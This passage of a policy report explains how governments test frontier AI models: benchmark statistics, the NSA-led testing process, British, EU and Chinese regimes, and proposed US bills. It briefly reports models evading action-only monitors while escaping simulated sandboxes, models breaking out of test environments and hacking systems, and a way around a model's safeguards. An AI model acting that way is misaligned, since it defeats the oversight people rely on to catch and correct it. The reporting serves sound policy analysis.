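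GLM-5.2's 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is a convenient example. Suppose evaluators assume that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, then:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The benchmark has 285 tasks, so the standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the figure in CAISI's report. With the same score on a shorter or longer test, the result would be:

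| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 points | 22% to 57% |
| 285 | 2.9 points | 34% to 45% |
| 2,850 | 0.9 points | 38% to 41% |

Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% on the same benchmark, 9.1 points more than GLM-5.2. With 285 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 17 points, so Opus 4.8 is probably better, though perhaps not by much. With only 30 tasks, the interval would run from about −16 to 34 points, and evaluators could not tell which model was better. Both intervals treat the two scores as independent, but the models attempted the same tasks, so evaluators can often narrow the interval by comparing results task by task.

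The assumption about sampling matters most when scores are close to 0 or 100. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, GPT-5.5's score in CAISI's table is 100.0 ± 0.0. This is accurate for those 30 problems, because the model solved them all. But a model that failed one such problem in ten would still solve all 30 about 4% of the time, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 never fails on problems of this kind. To calculate the margin of error, an evaluator has to decide whether the score describes performance on the benchmark alone or the wider ability it is meant to measure.

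Adding tasks reduces only this sampling error. If a model has seen the answers in training, or the tasks look nothing like a real attack, a test with 2,850 tasks will give a precise score that doesn't reflect how well the model could carry one out.

### Measuring how much AI helps people

A benchmark usually measures what a model can do by itself. A government may care more about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. A model might do well on a test but add little to what a person could find with a search engine, or it might fail at the whole task but help someone complete the one step they couldn't do alone.

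On November 24, 2026, the center published NIST's draft guide to measuring this, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized experiment. Suppose 100 volunteers try to repair a broken computer network. All can search the web, and a random half can also use the model. If 30 of the 50 with the model succeed, and 20 of the 50 without it, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, so the model's true effect could be large or close to zero.

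The remedy is again a larger sample, but that is much harder to get when the test needs volunteers. A computer can work through hundreds of benchmark tasks overnight, whereas each extra volunteer may have to give up hours or days. The result also depends on which volunteers are chosen, since a model that turns beginners into competent technicians may not help experts. For dangerous tasks, evaluators have to use a harmless substitute and hope that the result applies to the real task.

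### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a new testing process and requires them to consult NIST. The NSA is responsible for electronic spying and for protecting the government's most sensitive networks.

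The process starts with a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a set threshold on the benchmark can become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others as appropriate.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

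Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on October 1, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals have a similar tool. Government access could begin on September 1. The public might wait much longer, because the 30 days come before the release to partners. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer can offer the government one week or decline to take part without breaking any rule.

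A classified benchmark has the same advantage as NIST's hidden photographs, but the results are less open. Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements.

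The relevant section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order to turn the 30 days into a compulsory wait. The clause applies only to that section and does not affect any powers under other laws.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The department cited a reported way around the safeguards and concerns about foreign access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the release of GLM-5.2, instead reports that the government restricted both models to US citizens and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. In both accounts, officials limited access to a model that was already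 public, which CAISI's voluntary agreements would not have let them do.

In July, the Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to participate, the criteria for a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order set no threshold and provided no new funding. Developers might also hesitate to participate because government testers could ask probing questions about how they built and trained a model. If sensitive details about many models are stored in federal computer systems, those systems become a more attractive target for hackers.

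### What is known since August

The agencies had until August 1 to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the testing program existed by late August and that the NSA had a key role in it. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders have little way of knowing which models the NSA has designated, how much of the 30 days it has used, or whether a test has ever led a developer to delay or change a model.

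It is also unclear how the NSA's program fits with CAISI's. The order does not mention CAISI's agreements, so a developer may face two groups of government testers who want the same model at the same time. CAISI has meanwhile published less about particular models. The most recent model evaluation in NIST's list of CAISI updates is the GLM-5.3 assessment from September. The newer entries are the draft on uplift and a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

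## Can a government compel a developer to submit a model for testing?

CAISI tests American models before release because their developers have agreed to let it. British evaluators also need the developer's consent. The European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since August 2026 and can fine a developer that refuses, but developers don't need its approval to release a model. In China, a company must pass an official review before it opens a chatbot to the public. Several American proposals would create similar powers, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

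A government can have the power to examine a model without the power to stop its release, or the reverse. The US Commerce Department had no general right to test Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it restricted access to two of them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, at the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its staff test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, study how people might lose control of a model, and try to break developers' safeguards. The institute is not a regulator, and it does not declare models safe.

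No law obliges a developer to give the institute a model. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release, but Politico reported the following April that three of the four main developers had not yet given the institute pre-release access to their latest models. Cooperation improved later in 2024 with the joint British and American tests. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its manifesto that summer, but developers still give the institute access voluntarily.

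A tester that depends on developers' consent may also have to be discreet about their models. When the institute published its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models it had tested only by colours, such as Red and Purple. It now names many of the models it tests. It also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so that other testers can use the same methods.

In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which it could test only with Anthropic's consent because the company had decided not to release the model to the public. The institute gave the model ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

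Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, so the average number of steps is more informative. For the best American models, that average had passed 28 by July.

### The EU's power to demand a model

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

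The AI Office's powers increase in steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information, including the results of its own safety tests.

2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do so to check whether the provider is complying with the law, if the information it has received is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

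3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach it) or by other technical means, including the source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

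A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or ignores an order under Article 93. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

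These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they do not create a licensing system. A provider can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to test it, and millions of people may be using it before officials find a problem. Recall would do little for an open-weight model. Fines also cannot guarantee access to a model, since a company could try to leave the European market rather than share its source code.

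The Commission began by requesting more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents in autumn 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Britain's institute addressed the same subject in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. When it told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

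In an open letter reported by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, "from evaluations to market removal and fines". They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is a strong argument, because a provider whose own tests missed a dangerous ability can answer every question honestly and still misinform the Commission.

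### China's compulsory filing

China's government reviews generative AI services before the public can use them. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* likens recent American policy to this system, but CAISI concentrates on dangerous abilities, while the Chinese review mostly covers the content of a service's responses to users.

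The provider first assesses itself. The national standard for this, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024, TC260-003. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. It tells the provider to build three banks of questions and set these pass marks:

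| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse anything remotely sensitive. The document also sets requirements for training data. For example, people must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

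A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to catch most services that are slightly below standard. If a model's answers are acceptable 88% of the time, the standard error on the sample is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point, so the model would reach 90% only about 3% of the time. But the test is weakened because the provider writes the questions, draws the sample and grades the answers, and can adjust the model and try again.

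The authorities therefore run their own tests. The provider sends its assessment and question banks to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office tests the service before the national office makes its decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that "weren't very clear", and that the whole process took months.

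Chinese regulators can thus keep a service closed until they are satisfied, a power the AI Office lacks. But the measures do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally without offering it to the public in mainland China. The 2024 document also warns about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers, and no test in the table would fail a model for being very good at breaking into computer networks.

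### What the American proposals would change

The United States has relied on voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements, and on the companies' promises in the White House Accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in preparation by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also drafted a bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an outline of another.

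Representative Lori Trahan's **FRONTIER Act** would use private testers called independent verification organizations, which the government would license. She issued a revised summary on November 19, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The details here come from the July version, described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

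A developer would have to hire a verifier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. A very useful model could therefore be riskier than a less useful one and still pass.

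A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

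The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

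Senator Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent verification organizations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, although the executive order expressly declines to authorize compulsory licensing.

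This approval requirement changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a verifier finds that a model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but cannot tell whether it would work outside the test. The July version of FRONTIER would allow the release unless the secretary could make at least a preliminary determination of imminent risk. MONITOR would delay the release until the government was satisfied.

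The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Internal use matters because a company may use a model for its own research months before selling it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

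Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, routine testing would probably not begin until the middle of 2028.

Anthropic's draft bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models and "submit them to independent evaluation", a company spokesperson said, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The evaluators would be private and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a risk, and make that case separately from any evaluator's findings.

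*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

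Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, a much stronger power than the one in his company's October draft. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

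| Proposal | Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies? | Who can block a model, and on what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July details) | Licensed private verifiers | No | Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination for a 45-day order |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No | The government, by withholding the approval needed for release |
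| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Yes | Secretary of Commerce, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers | Evaluators inside, not necessarily government staff | The government, if training is risky |

### Why compel developers at all?

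The simplest argument for compulsion is that a developer can refuse a voluntary test. The companies that volunteer may also be the more careful ones, so the government would learn least about the models that most need testing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that legislation is needed to make all companies accept them. In his view, Congress has already made the mistake of leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

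A developer can also agree to a test but set terms that make it less useful. It might provide the model only a few days before release, withhold the version without safeguards, or insist that the results stay private. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that some of the best independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal right of access would let evaluators ask for what a test requires without worrying that the developer might exclude them from the next one.

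Competition makes voluntary testing less reliable. If one company delays a model by a month for testing and its rival does not, the first company may lose customers. A law that applies to both removes much of that disadvantage, at least within one country. According to Uuk, European officials have warned that fierce competition is already leading companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

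Supporters of the SAFE AI Act also point to the incidents of 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Those incidents show that developers' precautions can fail, but they are weaker evidence for compulsory testing before release, since some of the break-ins happened during tests. A government evaluator who set up a test badly could cause the same kind of accident.

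### Delay, capture and political misuse

Compulsory testing can delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and a government team needs four weeks to test each one. Testing them all would take 120 weeks of work, but two teams can do only about 100 in a year. The queue would grow until the government hired more testers, shortened the tests or let some models through untested.

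The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about one proposed testing regime, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Washington Examiner article prefers licensed private verifiers. It argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, and that a market would draw money and talent into finding out. If it is right about the science, a law could compel a developer to submit a model for testing, but the result would reveal little about whether the model is safe, whoever ran the test.

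The second objection is that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would have to obey the law it is helping to design. But the July version of FRONTIER requires a verifier only for companies with billions of dollars in both revenue and AI spending, so start-ups would avoid that cost. Capture could more plausibly happen through details such as the provision in Anthropic's draft under which evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reports.

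The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. An official who can block a model for being dangerous might also block it because its developer has criticized the president, or because the model gives unwelcome answers. China's review openly includes political content. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" in the United States had targeted it. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who says the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

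Courts can limit this danger, but they slow the process. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can block a model, which protects developers well but could leave a dangerous model in use until the case is decided. The July version of FRONTIER lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. A secretary acting in bad faith could still use a preliminary determination to keep a company's model off the market for 45 days. Because rivals release new models every few months, that delay might do lasting damage even if the company later won.

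## When does EU law require a notified body, and what does it check?

The AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model first and answer officials' questions afterwards. Providers of high-risk AI systems, however, must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them or putting them into use. Most will do this themselves, through internal control. The Act requires a notified body mainly for biometric systems, such as the airport's face recognition, and for AI in products that already needed an outside assessor, such as many medical devices.

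### Which systems need an outside assessor

A system can be high-risk if people use it in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third party to assess the product.

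As Jacobs and colleagues explain, the Act exempts a system in the eight areas if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that files job applications by date would probably be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants would not.

Article 43 then determines who checks the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the text, providers in seven of the eight areas must use internal control. Under this procedure, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Officials can ask for the documents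 later, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the sale.

The Commission can extend the notified bodies' role to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason not to extend their role.

Annex III's biometrics category treats software as high-risk if it is meant to identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or recognize their emotions. This includes an airport system that searches for faces in a crowd. A passport gate is not high-risk on this ground, because the category excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity.

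A provider of a listed biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or has applied common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

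Outside checks on biometric systems will therefore probably become rarer as standards become available. This makes some sense, because a provider following a detailed standard has fewer judgments to make. But providers can misapply a standard, and under internal control nobody else has to check the provider's work before the system is sold.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and the provider cannot choose a private firm. The Act steers member states towards their data protection authorities for this role. This is a government-run audit within a mostly private system, and it does not cover all police software. Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence is classed under law enforcement, not biometrics, so its provider assesses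 it alone.

The Commission's AI Office has also had a role since July 2026, under a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a company that builds a face recognition system on its own general-purpose model applies to the Commission if the system needs third-party assessment. The Commission then hands the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the job at once if the body does it badly. The same procedure applies to high-risk systems within very large online platforms, but not to AI in regulated products or to systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

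### AI inside regulated products

For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in the law covering that product, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, would go to a notified body for medical devices, which would examine the robot's AI along with its motors and blades.

Jacobs and colleagues found that most of these product laws use procedures very different from the AI Act's. Under the original Act, an assessor could examine an AI system without looking at how the company managed quality. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments corrected this but dropped the rules on examining technical documentation, so for some products an assessor might have looked only at the company and never at the AI. The final text requires assessors to examine both the company's quality management and the AI system's technical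 documentation.

Jacobs and colleagues identified another gap that remains. If a product's law does not require third-party assessment, AI in that product does not become high-risk by this route, even if the product is dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside assessor, so custom software that helps doctors decide on treatment can avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements, even where a mistake could kill the patient.

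The amended Act also confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

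Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay does not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so a provider could probably apply for a certificate early if it found a notified body ready to do the work.

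If the airport's supplier starts selling its system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private airport could keep using an unassessed system as long as the supplier made no significant changes to its design. This gives suppliers a reason to start selling before the deadline and then put off major improvements.

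The regulation also narrows the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Lift software that predicts demand and sends cars to busy floors would normally not be a safety component, but software that stops the doors from closing on people would be. AI also does not become high-risk just because a product needs outside assessment for something unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

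The largest change in scope is that machinery joins vehicles and aircraft on a list of products exempt from most of the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues had noted that EU machinery law already requires a third party to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. That requirement does not depend on the AI Act. But the assessor of a factory robot will apply the AI Act's requirements only if lawmakers write them into the machinery rules.

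More exemptions may follow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

| System | Who checks it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
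| Biometric system, without them or with standards only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The same system, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III systems, such as hiring software | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
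| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Whoever the product's own law requires | Depends on the product's own law |

### The missing standards

Late standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2026, they published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

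That standard will not free the airport's supplier from using a notified body. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS's guide to a draft from October 2025, explains that the standard turns Article 17, the Act's rules on quality management, into controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check. But the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the AI system itself, covering requirements such as accuracy and training data. Until those standards or common specifications exist, every biometric provider within the high-risk rules will need outside assessment.

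A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed whether it fulfils the law and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, following the standard creates a presumption that a system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

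The people who write these standards have a great deal of influence, because they help decide how accurate a face recognition system must be and their work lets a provider avoid an outside assessor. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organization, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the drafting committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations. The Commission had answered its earlier request for these documents by saying that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

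The European Commission told the inquiry that seven of its officials followed the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems but do not draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, remained concerned about secrecy. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has recognized an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The court has not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants.

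Anjinho announced her decision on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision leaves private bodies to draft the standards, so the complaint about secrecy still has force even though the Commission broke no rule.

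### Applying to a notified body

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes an outside assessment in which the notified body examines the provider's quality management system (how the company develops, tests and monitors its AI) and the technical documentation for the particular AI system.

Suppose the private company that runs the airport wants to spot 500 people it has barred from the terminal for theft or for attacking staff, and its supplier applies in January 2028, before harmonised standards for accuracy and data are ready. The earlier example of a list of people wanted by the police would raise a different problem, because that use might be prohibited, and no certificate could make a prohibited use lawful. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places among the practices the Act prohibits, with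 narrow exceptions.

The supplier chooses a notified body and sends it:

- a description of its quality management system and of how it keeps that system effective
- a list of all the AI systems the quality management system covers
- the technical documentation for each of those systems
- a written declaration that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body

The supplier must also apply for an assessment of the technical documentation of the face recognition system it wants to sell. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from approaching several at once and keeping the most favorable answer. A supplier can apply elsewhere after a refusal, but Article 45 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to inform one another about certificates they have refused.

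### The company and its documents

The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17. It would check who can approve a new version of the software, how engineers test it, where the training photographs come from, and what happens when an airport reports a wrongful stop. It then sends the supplier its decision, with reasons. If the supplier later wants to change the quality management system or add another AI system to it, the notified body has to examine the change.

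The notified body next compares the technical documentation, which describes how the supplier designed, trained and tested the system, with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers each of these requirements, which concern risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Smaller companies can provide their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

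Some requirements are specific enough to check directly. For example, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it. If guards use the system to identify travellers, the notified body can check whether the supplier designed their screens for two separate confirmations, or whether one guard could send a colleague after a traveller without a second confirmation.

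Accuracy is harder to assess because the Act requires an "appropriate" level but sets no maximum false match rate. Without a harmonised standard with more detail, the notified body has to decide what is appropriate for an airport with 500 people on its watchlist, and another notified body could reasonably decide differently.

The notified body can examine the data as well as the documents. Where relevant and necessary for the assessment, the supplier must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection with security safeguards. For face recognition, the assessor can then count how many photographs show older women or people with dark skin instead of relying on the supplier's description.

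A notified body may face a legal obstacle in getting access to sensitive data. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, lets a provider use data such as ethnicity to detect bias when no other data would do. One condition is that no other parties may access those data. The article does not specify whether a notified body counts as another party, so a provider might cite it to withhold the data that would reveal unequal error rates.

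### Further tests

If the documents leave a question unanswered, the notified body can require the supplier to provide more evidence or run more tests. If the notified body is not satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

Suppose the documentation gives a false match rate of one in a million. With 500 people on the watchlist and 50,000 travellers a day, the airport should expect about 25 false alarms daily. The assessor notices that the supplier's test photographs include very few women over 65 and asks for separate results for them. The supplier has too few photographs to calculate a reliable rate, so the notified body runs the software on a new set. When it compares women over 65 with the people on the watchlist, the false match rate is one in 20,000.

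By the same formula as before, the false alarms divide like this:

| Travellers | Number per day | False match rate | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 65 | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5% | about 49 |
| Everyone else | 48,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | about 24 |

The airport should therefore expect about 73 false alarms a day, nearly three times as many as the documentation implies. Women over 65 are 4% of travellers but would account for two-thirds of the alarms. The supplier reported its average honestly, but that average came from a test that included few of the people for whom the software worked worst. (The numbers are invented, though NIST found a larger gap than this between groups for one real algorithm.)

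### Access to the model

The notified body may still not know why the software confuses older women with one another. Annex VII allows it to examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but only if this is necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements. The notified body must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. Access is also subject to EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

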